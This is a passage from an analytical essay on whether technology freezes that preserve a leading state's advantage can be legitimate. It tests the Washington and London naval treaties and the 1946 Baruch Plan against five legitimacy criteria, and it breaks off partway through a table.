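# Whether freezes that lock in an existing technological lead can be legitimate

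## What a freeze preserves and what legitimacy requires

A technology freeze halts the growth of some capability, such as battleships, nuclear warheads or the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI). It may hold everyone at current levels or at some other set limit. States have agreed to freezes by treaty, and strong states have imposed them on weaker ones. Supporters usually argue that the technology, or a race to build more of it, endangers everyone. States that are behind usually object that a freeze keeps the leader ahead. Governments raised that objection to the naval treaties of the 1920s and to several nuclear agreements after 1945, and it came up again with the proposals of 2025 and 2026 to slow the development of AI.

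The leading state is the state ahead in the capability at issue, and a trailing state is any state behind it. Trailing states range from close rivals to countries with almost none of the capability, so their interests in a freeze can be quite different.

### Three shapes of limit

Suppose a leading state has 100 units of some capability and a trailing state has 40. Under a freeze in place, neither may add more, so the holdings stay at 100 and 40. A fixed ratio allots the two states unequal shares in a set proportion. A ratio of 5:2 would match their current holdings, and a ratio of 5:3 would let the trailing state build up to 60 while the leader stayed at 100. A common ceiling sets the same upper limit for every state. If the ceiling is 100, the leader has to stop, but the trailing state may keep building until it also has 100.

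How much any of these limits disadvantages the trailing state depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the leader's capability would grow 1.5-fold a year and the trailing state's 1.8-fold. The leader starts with 2.5 times the trailing state's capability (100 / 40), and this ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.2 a year (1.8 / 1.5). The trailing state therefore catches up after ln 2.5 / ln 1.2 years, or just over five. The table shows each state's holdings year by year, first with these growth rates and then with the rates swapped.

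| Year | Leader (1.5-fold) | Trailing state (1.8-fold) | Leader (1.8-fold) | Trailing state (1.5-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 1 | 150 | 72 | 180 | 60 |
| 2 | 225 | 130 | 324 | 90 |
| 3 | 338 | 233 | 583 | 135 |
| 4 | 506 | 420 | 1,050 | 203 |
| 5 | 759 | 756 | 1,890 | 304 |
| 6 | 1,139 | 1,360 | 3,401 | 456 |

If the trailing state is growing faster, a freeze in place at year 0 keeps it from catching up. It would have matched the leader by year 5, but under the freeze it still has only two fifths as much. A common ceiling of 100 lets it reach equality sooner. Growing 1.8-fold a year, the trailing state reaches the ceiling in about nineteen months, instead of taking five years to catch a leader that was still growing.

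With the rates swapped, the trailing state is falling further behind every year. Left alone, the leader would have more than six times as much by year 5. A freeze in place holds the ratio at 2.5, so here the limit that seems to favour the leader protects the weaker party. (Whether that party gains on balance also depends on how dangerous the technology is, which is a longer calculation.)

Even when the trailing state is catching up in proportion, the absolute gap widens at first, from 60 units at the start to about 104 in year 3, before it closes. If the leader's surplus in units is what matters militarily, a fast-growing trailing state's position worsens for several years before it improves, and a short freeze might even suit it. If the freeze ended after three years and growth resumed at the old rates, it would delay equality to about year 8 but not prevent it. All of this assumes known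 growth rates, but in practice the rates are forecasts, and each side has an interest in the forecast that helps its case.

### The entrenchment objection

The entrenchment objection is the claim that a freeze is unjust because it makes a temporary lead lasting. It was raised early and clearly against the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Spectator (1963) reported that China and Albania, and more quietly France, believed the established nuclear powers were using the treaty to consolidate their military superiority. The United States had by then conducted 259 tests, the Soviet Union 126 and Britain 21. The magazine asked why, if testing poisoned the air, these powers had chosen to stop just as challengers were arriving. The ban fell mainly on states that had not finished testing, because those that had finished kept what they had learned. It had this effect even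 though it applied to every party alike and so, on its face, was nothing like a freeze in place.

Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. The lead is temporary. Without the freeze, trailing states would close it.
2. The freeze makes the lead lasting.
3. The lead gives the leading state power over the others.
4. No state is entitled to such power merely because it arrived first.

These claims are supposed to imply that the freeze is unjust. Only the claim about entitlement is moral. The claims about how long the lead would last, what effect the freeze has and what power results are factual, and each can be false in a given case.

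The claim that the lead is temporary is a forecast, and the swapped growth rates show how it can be wrong. The lead can also be temporary relative to one trailing state but not another, so a close rival may have a good objection to a freeze while a country far behind has no good objection to the same treaty.

Whether the freeze makes the lead lasting depends on its terms. A common ceiling at the leader's level does not, at least on paper. A freeze with a sunset clause, which ends the restriction on a set date unless the parties renew it, may not either. But there is some reason to doubt that a freeze will end when its terms say it will. The international lawyer Franck, in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, observes that old rules attract compliance just because they are old, even when they are unjust. A freeze that begins as an emergency measure may gain this kind of authority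 with each year it stays in force.

The claim about power varies most with the technology. A state with far more nuclear weapons than its neighbour can threaten it, while a state with more refrigerant gas factories has little more than a commercial advantage. Additional weapons may also add less power as arsenals grow, since a trailing state that can deter an attack with 40 warheads has less to fear from the leader's 100.

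The moral premise looks like the safest of the four, and in one sense international law already contains it. Franck counts the equality of states among the ground rules that bind every member of the international community, and quotes an American chief justice who said in 1825 that no principle was more universally acknowledged. But this is equality of entitlements, which has never meant equal fleets or wealth. Kingsbury, in *Sovereignty and Inequality*, argues that the concept of sovereignty has allowed international law to neglect the inequality between societies. So a leading state can answer that nobody promised its rivals equal power.

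That answer seems to miss that a freeze in place turns a difference in holdings into a difference in rights. Before the freeze, the leader has more than the trailing state, but both are free to build. Afterwards, the trailing state does wrong if it builds what the leader may lawfully keep. Setting entitlements by what each party already has or uses is called grandfathering, and it is as familiar from pollution control as from arms control.

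The word "merely" still leaves the leader room to claim that it earned its position through investment, or that it would keep a dangerous technology more safely than its rivals would. Those are separate grounds and need their own defence. The argument also has a gap at the end, because even if a freeze is unjust, it does not immediately follow that states may ignore it.

### Legitimacy as a standard and as a belief

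Legitimacy is different from justice, and it has two meanings. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) calls an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes the right to make rules and to penalize breaking them. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if it is widely believed to have that right. It can be legitimate in either sense without the other. Trailing states may go along with an indefensible freeze because they see no way out of it, or denounce a defensible one because they want the weapons.

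*Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, by Hurd, uses only the second meaning and makes no claim about the moral worth of any rule. Hurd distinguishes three reasons a state might obey a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule ought to be obeyed. He suggests that obedience based on coercion would come with heavy spending on surveillance and enforcement, and with poor compliance whenever the enforcer isn't watching. These signs help with historical cases, where governments rarely state their real motives.

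The moral standard is harder to define. For Buchanan and Keohane, a legitimate institution gives those under its rules a "content-independent" reason to comply, one that holds whether or not they approve of the particular rule. Club members have such a reason if they agreed to follow the rules when they joined. Under a legitimate freeze, a trailing state would have reason to stay within its limit even if it thought the limit too low and could gain by cheating undetected.

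Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just. People disagree so much about what justice requires that insisting on fully just institutions would leave the world with hardly any. Progress towards justice also needs working institutions, so withholding support from every imperfect one would hinder that progress. If they are right, a freeze could treat a trailing state unjustly and the state could still have reason to comply while it presses for better terms. But their standard also requires what they call minimal moral acceptability, which means that an institution must not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, including physical security and subsistence. A freeze that kept a poor country from technology it needed to feed its people would fail this requirement, whatever its other merits.

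Franck instead treats fairness as the wider idea, made up of legitimacy and distributive justice. In his narrow sense, a rule is legitimate when people believe that those who made and applied it followed what he calls right process. Legitimacy and justice often conflict, because legitimacy favours order and stable expectations while justice favours change. This describes the dispute over freezes rather well, since the leading state generally argues for order and the trailing state for change. Buchanan and Keohane object that Franck does not distinguish clearly enough between what is legitimate and what people believe is legitimate. The objection seems right, and it limits what his work can prove. But his account of which features make states regard a rule as fair is still a good guide to what a trailing state will complain about.

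### Five tests

Put together, the two accounts yield five questions that one can ask of any freeze, whatever the technology.

*Free consent.* Franck reports that international law has historically treated the consent of states as necessary for a legitimate rule, though not always as sufficient. Buchanan and Keohane add that consent does little to make anything legitimate unless it is substantially voluntary. Their example is the World Trade Organization, where membership is hardly voluntary for a weak democracy because staying out would do it so much harm. Taken strictly, this standard would mean that weak states almost never consent freely, so it helps to distinguish two sources of harm from refusing a freeze. Some of the harm comes from the situation, because the race continues without a freeze, and that is bad for a weak state even if the leader does nothing to make it worse. The leader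 adds other harm by threatening sanctions, attack or the withdrawal of protection. A freeze fails the test if a state under the limit never agreed to it, or agreed because of the leader's threats. Harm that comes from the situation weakens consent without cancelling it, though Buchanan and Keohane might give it more weight.

Buchanan and Keohane give special standing to the consent of democracies that respect rights, and they reject requiring every state's consent because that would give tyrannies a veto. Their approach seems too narrow for freezes. A limit on a strategic technology works only if the states able to build it comply, whatever their form of government, and their populations live with the result. It is more sensible to count every state's consent without treating any single refusal as decisive.

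*Fair procedure* depends on who wrote the terms, who judges compliance, and whether the rule is clear and treats like cases alike. To show why clarity matters, Franck compares two definitions of the continental shelf, the part of the seabed that belongs to a coastal state. A 1958 convention extended it to a depth of 200 metres, or as far beyond that as anyone could exploit the resources, which Franck thought amounted to no rule at all. A 1982 convention fixed distances and depths. A freeze "at current levels" with no agreed count of those levels has the same weakness as the 1958 text. To illustrate unequal treatment of like cases, Franck imagines a scheme that forgives the debts of poor countries whose names begin with A to M. Everyone would find it unfair, because the alphabet has nothing to do with debt.

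A cut-off date can look arbitrary. The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. A defender can justify stopping growth on a particular day because any halt has to start on some day, but that doesn't justify making the shares held on that day permanent. A freeze is procedurally illegitimate if the leader alone drafts the terms or rules on violations, if the text is too vague to establish what counts as a violation, or if its purpose cannot explain the line it draws between states. Accountability alone does not make a freeze legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors.

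*Fair distribution of burdens.* A rule can distribute burdens fairly without treating every country exactly equally. Franck shows that exceptions for poorer countries are common in international law, and argues that they leave a rule coherent as long as they follow a principle that fits the rule's purpose. World trade rules, for example, forbid members to favour some trading partners over others but allow temporary preferences for products from the least developed countries, because the rules' purpose is to increase trade for everyone.

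The burden of a freeze is hard to measure. In the first version of the example, the leader forgoes about 659 units of growth over five years and the trailing state about 716. Those losses are nearly equal, but the trailing state also loses its chance of equality, while the leader is spared a rival. Difficulties like this lead some to give up on fairness altogether. One contribution to Opinio Juris' *LJIL Symposium Vol 25-2* (2012), on climate treaties, warns that once a treaty has to be fair as well as mutually beneficial, conflicting moral intuitions accumulate until the talks stall. This objection is strong against a demand for the fairest possible split, but much weaker against a modest threshold. A freeze fails this modest test if trailing states give up clearly more than the leader and get neither compensation (technology, money, security guarantees or a say in decisions) nor room to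 catch up.

*Benefit compared with having no agreement.* Buchanan and Keohane hold that global institutions are justified mainly by providing benefits that states could not get otherwise. A freeze has to be compared with the future that would follow without one, not with the present, which is why the growth rates matter so much. The comparison also has to be made separately for each state, since a large gain in the leader's security could hide a loss for everyone else. A freeze fails this test if a trailing state subject to the limit would be better off with no agreement.

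Trailing states may pass this point more often than they admit. Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states' dominance inside institutions than from what those states do outside them. But the second, stricter part of their criterion puts an institution's legitimacy in doubt if a feasible alternative would bring significantly greater benefits without excessive transition costs. A freeze in place that is better than an arms race may still be much worse than a common ceiling that the leader could have accepted but did not.

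A freeze's legitimacy depends partly on whether promises are kept over time. A trailing state usually gives up its growth at once and receives its side of the bargain later, as aid, the leader's own reductions or an end to the restriction. Under Buchanan and Keohane's criterion of institutional integrity, an institution's legitimacy is in serious doubt when what it does differs grossly and persistently from what it professes. They cite research by Randall Stone showing that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s systematically relaxed its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A freeze fails this test if the leader keeps its advantage without delivering what it promised in return, if enforcement spares the leader's friends, or if a temporary restriction has no working way to end.

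Secrecy is a particular problem because a trailing state often cannot see whether the leader has stopped. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders who cannot get information to a used-car buyer who is not allowed to have a mechanic look at the car. The buyer is entitled to assume the worst, and they think states that cannot inspect are too.

Failing one of the five tests does not by itself make a freeze illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane treat their criteria as what the philosopher John Rawls called "counting principles", so an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, likewise holds that international institutions can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds even if they were not agreed to under free and fair conditions. A freeze that the leader pushed through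 could therefore have some claim to obedience if it prevented a disaster.

Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution might fail one or two of their criteria and still be legitimate in extraordinary circumstances. These might be circumstances in which no feasible alternative exists, the outcome without any institution is grim enough, and the institution has the resources and political will to correct its defect. A leading state that invokes catastrophe to justify a freeze will naturally emphasize the grim outcome. On this account, it would also have to show that no fairer limit was available and that it intends to correct the unfairness.

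## Naval ratios between the wars, 1922 to 1936

At the end of the First World War Britain still had the strongest navy, but the United States and Japan were building battleships fast enough to overtake it. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by offering to stop building big-gun warships, and to scrap some, if the other naval powers did the same. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the resulting Five-Power Treaty on 6 February 1922.

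The treaty, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), sets a total tonnage for capital ships, which were the battleships and battle cruisers. It defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches.

| State | Capital ships (tons) | Share of American limit | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
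|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

The first three capital-ship figures are in the ratio 5:5:3, which is a fixed ratio in the sense used here. The treaty also came close to a freeze in place, because the parties agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years from November 1921, with a few listed exceptions. It ran until 31 December 1936, the earliest date on which any party could end it for all five by giving two years' notice.

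France objected most loudly to its share, because it wanted a battle fleet equal to Japan's and larger than Italy's. John Maurer, in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), explains that the French delegates gave way because France could not afford to match Japan while it was rebuilding after the war, and because it had no large building programme to bargain with. France and Italy, the two smallest navies, could lay down new ships in 1927, 1929 and 1931 and, unlike the other three navies, could fit larger guns in their existing ships. France also refused any limit on the numbers of cruisers and submarines, and the lack of one caused much of the later trouble.

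### Why Japan settled for 60 per cent

The Japanese navy had held since 1907 that it needed 70 per cent of American strength. Sadao Asada writes, in another chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, that Japanese planners assumed a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would have to be at least 1.5 times the size of the defending fleet. With Japan at 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large, which was too small to attack, but with Japan at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times as large, which was enough. American naval planners made much the same estimate, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, and asked for their margin because of it. On both navies' assumptions, the ten-point difference therefore decided whether an American attack could succeed.

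Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 per cent anyway. He had designed the "eight-eight fleet", Japan's programme to build eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, and had concluded that the country could not pay for it. As early as 1919 he told a parliamentary committee that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. He thought the world war had shown that armaments were worth little without industry and commerce behind them, and that a country in Japan's position did better to avoid war with America through diplomacy.

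He also thought that American bases in the Philippines and Guam mattered more than the exact ratio, and in return for accepting the ratio he obtained Article XIX, which froze fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The United States could not strengthen the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, and Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same restriction on Formosa, the Kuriles and several other island groups. Hawaii was exempt, as was Singapore, which lay west of the line marking the British zone. But an American fleet sailing west from Hawaii would have had no strong base where it could repair and refuel. Maurer concludes that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

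Japan won a second concession over the battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes had proposed to count only finished ships, and Japan hurried to complete the *Mutsu* so that it would count. The other powers let Japan keep it, but the United States then finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, each scrapping older ships in exchange. Once the two American ships entered service, Japan's retained ships came to 301,320 tons against 525,850 for the United States, or about 57 per cent.

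Whether Japan was safer under the treaty limits than in an open race depends on how many ships each side would have built. Maurer counts twelve ships in the American programme roughly comparable to the British battle cruiser *Hood*, and names four large Japanese ships under construction. As a rough calculation, suppose both fleets start at the treaty limits and every new ship has the *Hood*'s 41,200 tons. If Japan finished its four ships, its fleet would reach 479,800 tons.

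| American ships finished, out of twelve | American fleet (tons) | Japanese fleet as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 525,000 | 91% |
| 4 | 689,800 | 70% |
| 7 | 813,400 | 59% |
| 12 | 1,019,400 | 47% |

If the United States had finished all twelve, Japan would have needed ten such ships, not four, to hold 70 per cent. It would also have faced American bases that Article XIX ruled out. But if Congress had refused to pay for more than three or four ships, Japan would have had its 70 per cent without any treaty. The break-even point is about seven ships, also the number that Maurer thinks would probably have been more than half built after another year.

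The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz has argued that the treaty was irrelevant because domestic politics would have stopped the race anyway. Maurer disagrees, and the record of American planning seems to support him. President Warren Harding told a friendly journalist that the United States would race if the others refused its offer. He also wanted the proposal to be generous enough that a foreign refusal would persuade Congress to support the building programme. Japan therefore could not count on Congress to stop the American ships, because a Japanese refusal was the event most likely to make Congress fund them.

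### The case against the ratio

Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, also started from America's industrial strength but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that the United States could safely keep a modest navy in peacetime because it could build a fleet quickly once war began, whereas Japan needed its ships in advance. Japan also needed to win early, because a long war would turn into a contest of production. He therefore thought that even equal limits would favour the United States, and that a lower limit for Japan would add to the American advantage.

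His second argument, which did not depend on strategy, was that Japan was entitled to parity as a sovereign state, so 70 per cent was already a concession. He regarded the American proposal as an unequal treaty, meant to freeze the existing position and end Japan's supremacy in its own region. This is nearly the same as the modern entrenchment objection, except that Japan was trying to preserve a regional lead of its own.

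Kato Tomosaburo overruled Kato Kanji. But a revised national defence policy, adopted in February 1923 under Kato Kanji's influence, named the United States as the main enemy of both army and navy and called a clash inevitable. Kato Tomosaburo died that August. The treaty also ended many officers' careers, and the naval academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before. Asada describes how the treaty's opponents formed a "fleet faction", strongest in the Naval General Staff, which planned operations, while the treaty's supporters held the main posts in the Navy Ministry.

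The supporters still had a strong case in 1928. That year a navy committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo judged the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous" to Japan, in strategy as well as cost, because it limited the navies of two much richer powers. This was a confidential assessment by the trailing state's own officers, so it is better evidence than anything the leading states said in public. But the committee also insisted that Japan had accepted 60 per cent only for capital ships and only in return for the freeze on bases. It wanted 70 per cent for all other warships.

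### The London compromise of 1930

The powers failed to agree on those other warships at Geneva in 1927 and tried again in London in 1930. Japan demanded 70 per cent of American tonnage in auxiliary ships overall, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. Its diplomats accepted a compromise that gave Japan almost exactly 70 per cent overall but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. The United States promised to delay three heavy cruisers so that Japan's actual proportion in that class would stay slightly above 70 per cent until 1936. Japan got parity in submarines, at 52,700 tons each. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also postponed the building of replacement battleships until the end of 1936.

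The Japanese naval staff disliked parity in submarines most. Japan planned to use submarines to wear down the American battle fleet as it crossed the Pacific, so it cared how many it had and hardly at all how many the Americans had. The equal limit was a third below the force it wanted. Japan was also asked to accept a lower ratio to American strength in heavy cruisers than it already had. Kato Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, pointed out that Japan had more than 80 per cent of American strength in these ships and 74 per cent in auxiliaries as a whole. In heavy cruisers, the freeze would therefore have let the leading state, the United States, recover a lead it had neglected.

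With the Emperor's encouragement, Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the compromise despite the naval staff's objections, and Japan signed on 22 April. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* records that Kato Kanji tried to take his protest to the Emperor. In July the Supreme Military Council told the Emperor that the navy opposed continuing the London treaty after 1936. Opponents claimed that the cabinet had infringed the Emperor's right of supreme command over the armed forces, and an assassin fatally wounded Hamaguchi that November. From 1933 a new navy minister, Osumi Mineo, forced the leading supporters of limitation to retire.

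### The demand for a common upper limit

In talks in London in the autumn of 1934, Japan asked for a "common upper limit" on tonnage and for the abolition or strict limitation of "aggressive" warships. It hoped the limit would be low enough to require substantial cuts in its own fleet. For capital ships, that would have meant a limit below 315,000 tons, with Britain and the United States each scrapping more than 210,000 tons.

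The British tried to give Japan equal status without an equal fleet. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, they offered a treaty whose preamble would recognise equal sovereign rights while each navy stayed at about its existing level. Privately, they called this a face-saving formula. The Japanese ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, answered that Japan would not be content with "shadow without substance". But in a later U.S. State Department record, Matsudaira assured the British that if they agreed to a common limit, Japan would never build up to it.

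Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the treaty, after all the other parties had declined its invitation to end it jointly. Italy had a particular reason to decline. Press' *America and Japan* (1934) reported from Rome that Italy would lose its right to parity with France if the treaty ended. The ratio system that Japan found humiliating was therefore valuable to Italy, a weaker state that feared a different rival.

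Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, gave the fullest reply at the London conference on 15 January 1936, recorded in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. Davis argued that the aim of limitation was equal security, which required unequal fleets because states differ in coastline, distance from rivals and scattered possessions. An equal navy would give a marked superiority to a country that geography already protected. If Japan and the United States each had ten battleships, for example, and the Americans kept four in the Atlantic, Japan could meet the other six with ten in its own waters.

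Japan argued that a rival could send its whole fleet to the Far East. According to a report in Papers Past, Lord Monsell replied for Britain that no government could strip its other territories of their defences to do that, and that the freeze on Pacific bases was Japan's best guarantee. Japan then left the conference.

Davis seems right that equal tonnage would not have meant equal security, and the Japanese navy's own figures support this. If an attacker needed a superiority of three to two, a fleet 70 per cent the size of the attacker's was enough for defence, and parity was more than enough. Japan could argue that technology had changed this calculation, since the new heavy cruisers had the range to operate across the Pacific. That was a reason to revise the figure, but hardly a reason for parity in every class of ship. But Davis had no good answer to the question of who should decide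 what equal security required. The leading states judged that the existing ratio provided equal security "as nearly as is humanly possible", and offered only cuts that would have left the ratio unchanged.

### Why the ratios failed

Historians differ over whether Japan left the treaty system because the ratio marked it as inferior, because it wanted a larger empire, or because one faction beat another. Rohan Mukherjee, in *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period* (2022), gives most weight to status. He argues that Japan accepted limits in 1922 to keep its place among the great powers, and that the American Immigration Act of 1924, which banned Japanese immigrants, convinced many moderates that the West would never treat Japan as an equal. Matsudaira's promise not to build up to a common limit fits his account, since a state that wanted only ships would have had little reason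 to offer it. The timing fits less well, because Kato Kanji had already denounced the ratio in 1921 and the Nomura committee endorsed the treaty four years after the Immigration Act.

One possible explanation for why Japan asked for a larger fleet than its old defensive doctrine required is that its aims changed after it seized Manchuria from China in 1931. A fleet large enough to defend the home islands was not necessarily large enough to keep the United States and Britain out of a war over China. Changed aims would also explain why the British responded to talk of a non-aggression pact by asking about Chinese independence. Yet hardly any of these ambitions were new in 1931. In its 1923 defence policy, Japan had already predicted war with America over China.

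Asada traces the collapse to the struggle inside the navy, and this seems the best explanation of the timing. The men who had thought the treaty good for Japan in 1928 had lost their posts by the time the government had to decide whether to renew it. The navy had also campaigned in public, as *Return to great power competition* describes, though it lost control of the debate after 1930 and had to work to regain it. But the treaty's opponents in the navy needed a grievance that other people shared, and the ratio gave them one that anybody could understand without knowing naval strategy.

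A 70 per cent ratio in 1922 might have weakened the fleet faction, since most of the navy had agreed on that figure. But it may not have saved the treaty, because Kato Kanji claimed a right to parity from the start and by the late 1920s thought even 70 per cent too low.

### The five tests

The Washington treaty does fairly well on free consent. Nobody threatened Japan with sanctions or attack, and Kato Tomosaburo told Tokyo that talk of Anglo-American coercion was "a fantasy". Japan did face pressure from the prospect of continued American warship building, which the United States had no duty to stop. That pressure made Japan's consent less free but did not invalidate it. France had less choice, because Britain, the United States and Japan would probably have gone ahead without it.

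Hughes wrote the first draft and surprised everyone with it, but Japan secured real changes. The text was unusually clear, listing every ship each navy could keep and defining the ton. The procedure's weakness was that Hughes set the shares by starting from the ships each state had already finished, which is grandfathering. Unequal fleets can provide equal security, but nobody worked out the shares from what each state needed for its defence.

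The burdens were reasonably fair between Japan and the United States. The United States, the leading state, gave up the larger building programme and the right to strengthen its forward bases. This was compensation that mattered to Japan, but Japan got no way to improve its share. The treaty also passes the test of benefit if the United States would otherwise have built at least seven of its twelve ships, and the Nomura committee's verdict suggests that Japan was still better off in 1928.

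The record on keeping promises is harder to judge. The time limit worked as written, and in the U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State, December 29, 1934*, Secretary Cordell Hull acknowledged Japan's right to leave. But in 1930 the leading states extended the ratio to heavy cruisers, though Japan thought it had conceded it only for battleships, and in 1936 they declined to change it. The treaty provided for conferences to reconsider its terms, but any change needed everyone's agreement, so a dissatisfied state could leave much more easily than it could renegotiate. When Japan left, the freeze on American and British bases in the western Pacific ended along with the ratio.

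## The Baruch Plan of 1946

All five parties to the naval treaties already owned the kind of weapon being divided up, but only the United States had atomic weapons when governments began to discuss limiting them in 1945. That November, the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a UN commission on the subject, and the Soviet Union agreed in December. The General Assembly created the twelve-member UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 and told it to seek the elimination of atomic weapons and to work "by separate stages", each of which would build confidence for the next. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for the US Congress, reports that the Soviet Union accepted stages mainly in exchange for making the Commission answerable to the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto.

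Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. His speech, reprinted as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), opened by telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He argued that there was no adequate defence against the bomb and that no country, even a neutral one, could escape the devastation of war. The United States therefore offered to give up a weapon that no other country yet had.

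### An owner for dangerous activities

Most of the plan came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee responsible for it. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led its technical consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve nearly the same steps, so the consultants doubted that inspectors could police this work if governments did it themselves.

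The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run everything dangerous, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Governments could still do research and generate power under licence. This would make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant that the Authority did not run would itself be a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. The consultants estimated that a government that seized the plant on its own soil would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, and other states could use that year to stop it.

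Once complete, this system would have left every state without bombs and about equally far from getting them.

Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry, but his main addition was punishment. He listed five offences, including possession of a bomb and interference with the Authority, and wanted the penalties to be "immediate, swift, and sure". Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment, so he proposed removing the veto for these offences. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the dispute over the veto was largely pointless, as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann said at the time, because the other great powers could go to war with one that broke the treaty whatever the Council decided.

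### The order of stages

The consultants did not want to write about stages, because they feared that a timetable would imply distrust of the Soviet Union, but Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush, a government science adviser, pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible, to show where Americans would stand if another country cheated.

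In outline, the American plan had this order:

1. The parties ratify a treaty, and the new Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium.
2. The Authority takes control of mines and plants in stages, and the United States releases the information needed for each stage.
3. When controls are working and penalties are in place, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over the remaining know-how.

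Nobody set a date for the last step, in which the United States would give up its bombs. Acheson's letter introducing the report said the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs even when the Authority opened. President Harry Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. In the later talks, the United States and its supporters would say only that the weapons should be eliminated once the safeguards clearly protected everyone.

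Until both states reached the plan's common ceiling, its terms would have been harder on the trailing state than a freeze in place. The Soviet Union would have had to stay at zero bombs while the United States kept its own and remained free to build more.

### Gromyko's reverse order

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty that put disarmament first. It would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own law. Two committees would then work out how to share scientific information and ensure compliance, and the veto would remain. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said the Security Council could impose sanctions under his plan too, but accused the Americans of greatly exaggerating the importance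 of inspection.

The first detailed attack on Baruch's plan in the Soviet press focused on the stages. *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, told the General Assembly in October that the plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly.

That was wrong about the final arrangement but close to the truth about the transition. Truman had accepted in 1945 that no nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons for long. Without a treaty, the American lead would end when another country built a bomb, but under Baruch's plan it would end when the United States and its supporters were satisfied with the controls, which might take much longer.

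At the end of December 1946 the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. Because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, the plan could go no further. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

### Who gives up what first

Each side wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Suppose a state gains 1 unit if both sides carry out the whole agreement, and loses 4 if it moves first and the other never follows. It should move first only if it thinks the probability that the other will follow is above 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 per cent. Splitting the agreement into stages lowers that threshold. If the first of ten steps risks a loss of only 0.4, and a partner that matches it will complete the rest, the required probability falls to 0.4 / (0.4 +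 1), or about 29 per cent.

This works only if both sides can divide their concessions into small steps and take turns. The Soviet concessions were hard to divide. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, wrote that the Soviet Union's only "two cards" were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Baruch's sequence would have required it to disclose at least its uranium at the start, while the Americans kept their bombs, factories, bombers and bases until they had that information. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the process partway through and lost little.

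The two sides' concessions also differed in how easily they could be reversed. If the agreement failed, the United States could restart a bomb factory, but the Soviet Union could not make the locations of its uranium secret again. In this respect Baruch's sequence was the wrong way round, because the concession that was easiest to reverse came last. The Americans had a similar worry about their technical secrets, which they could not take back after sharing them. In 1946 Soviet scientists were still struggling to build their first reactor, and even the American government's published account of the bomb project had helped them.

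The table sets out roughly what each side would have had if the agreement had collapsed at different points.

| Point of collapse | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch's order, after the uranium survey | Bombs, factories and knowledge of Soviet deposits | A bomb project with its uranium sources exposed |
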